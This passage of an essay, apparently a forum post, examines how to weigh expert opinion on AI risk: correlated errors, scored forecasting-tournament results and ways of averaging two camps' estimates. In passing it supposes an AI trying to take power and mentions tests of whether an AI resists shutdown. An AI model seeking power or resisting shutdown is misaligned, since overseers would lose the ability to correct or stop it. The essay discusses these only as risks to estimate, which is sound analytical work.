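How much a reader can learn from many experts depends on how correlated the experts' errors are, which is separate from whether an expert's answer to one question predicts their answer to another. Suppose researchers' forecasts for AGI are scattered between 2045 and 2055 regardless of their views on control, and AGI arrives in 2035. Their answers on timing and control would be uncorrelated, but every forecast would be too late. Conversely, suppose half the researchers put each of two risks at 10% and the other half put each at 50%. Their answers about the two risks would be perfectly correlated, but if the right figure for both is 30%, the two camps' errors would cancel out in the average.

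To see how shared errors matter, suppose each of n experts gives the true value plus an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors correlate at ρ. Their average then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m experts with independent errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
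|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many experts a survey recruits. Adding experts from another community can therefore help far more than adding experts from the same one. Suppose 90 researchers belong to one community and 10 to another, with a ρ of 0.5 within each and no shared errors between them. A simple average of all 100 is worth about 2.4 independent experts, while an equally weighted average of the two communities' averages is worth about 3.8.

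Nobody can calculate ρ for estimates of extinction, because the errors are unknown. Shared reading and meetups suggest it is above zero. Conversation among experts also makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If three researchers privately estimate a risk at 10%, 20% and 60%, then discuss it and all settle on 30%, a survey will find unanimity, although the group has no more evidence than before. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends that people state their impressions, which are based on evidence they have checked, separately from their beliefs, which also take account of other people's impressions. Surveys of AI experts could ask for both.

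### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
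| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had also been more worried about AI, but their forecasts give only limited support to their estimates of the risk, because the evidence favors their view of how fast AI improves, which is only one part of such an estimate. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each of the first four rows and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so treating them as independent counts much of the same evidence several times. If a single misjudgment about speed explains all four, the odds are closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two averages.

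Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more. The median expert forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so their errors were not entirely shared.

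The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems that participants who were more worried about AI and those who were less worried had equally good judgment. A rule that always predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, so we can learn little from the scores about who would recognize a sudden change.

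The result of a short-run question also can't favor one camp over another if both gave it the same probability. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. Another commenter quotes a passage from the 2023 report that describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least worried about AI.

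More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

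The errors went in both directions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, and at about 75% in a July update. Forecasts made for 2025 alone were often good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People who expected both fast progress in capabilities and slow economic change have therefore done well so far, although different camps often hold these two expectations.

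A camp's record of correct predictions should raise trust in its risk estimate only to the extent that the predictions and the estimate rest on the same premises. Suppose an alarmed researcher gives rapid progress an 80% chance, and a calm one gives it 20%. If progress is rapid, the first puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and the second puts it at 1%. If it is slow, both put it at zero. Their overall estimates are therefore 24% and 0.2%. Progress then turns out to be rapid, as the alarmed researcher expected, but this is not direct evidence about whether rapid progress is dangerous. The calm researcher should raise her overall estimate fivefold, to 1%, while the alarmed researcher's rises to 30%, so the gap between them grows.

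A general willingness to take strange possibilities seriously could connect the two forecasts. A comment on *Ingroup deference* argues that effective altruists deserve more trust because they took science-fiction possibilities seriously before many of them began to happen. This argument has some merit if people who dismiss extinction do so mainly because it sounds like science fiction. But a fair assessment would also count the strange possibilities that didn't happen, and someone who is open to strange ideas may still be bad at estimating their probability.

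AI forecasters raise the same difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Estimates of what would happen if AGI arrived early are conditional forecasts.

### When opinions don't form a bundle

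Loosely connected opinions may reflect an open mind, but a survey would also find them among people who hadn't thought about the subject. Someone who flipped a coin to agree or disagree with each of Joshi's nine statements would completely match one of the two party lines only once in 256 attempts. Joshi imagines a man called Bill who forms his opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative ones and five liberal ones. The argument about clustering doesn't apply to Bill, but that doesn't make his opinions any more rational. Vague questions also make opinions look loosely connected, because they add noise to the answers.

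Loosely connected opinions can also be inconsistent. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance that AI will try to take power and a 90% chance that it would succeed if it tried. These answers commit her to an 81% chance of a takeover. If she instead puts the chance of a takeover at 1%, her profession's opinions will look less tightly connected, but only because she hasn't compared her answers. Repeating the questions a few weeks later and asking for her reasons would help distinguish inattention from an unusual but considered view.

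An expert's considered disagreement with her own camp is especially useful to an outsider. If a safety researcher who is worried about AI in general thinks people will always be able to switch it off, she probably didn't pick up that opinion from her colleagues. Her reasons are worth reading, though she may have misunderstood the question or enjoy disagreeing.

### Choosing between two coherent camps

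A reader who meets two coherent camps can ask each how likely catastrophe is if AI has goals, and how likely it is if AI doesn't. If their answers match, the camps disagree only about whether AI will have goals, and she can concentrate on the evidence on that question. If they also disagree about how dangerous an AI with goals would be, she needs separate evidence about the danger, and neither camp's general reputation can replace it.

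Where the camps agree, she can be more confident, but not nearly as confident as she could be under Hedden's model. The thinkers in his model are independent and don't share errors, but both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI.

Splitting the difference between the two groups is not entirely neutral, because the result depends on how their estimates are averaged. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. Choosing between these methods means deciding how seriously to take the skeptics' very low number, which is a large part of what the two groups disagree about.

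But she may not need a single number to decide what to support. A pre-release test of whether an AI system resists shutdown is a small enough burden to be worthwhile at either 1.7% or 10%. Halting development for twenty years would be a far greater burden, so the difference between the two figures could matter a great deal.
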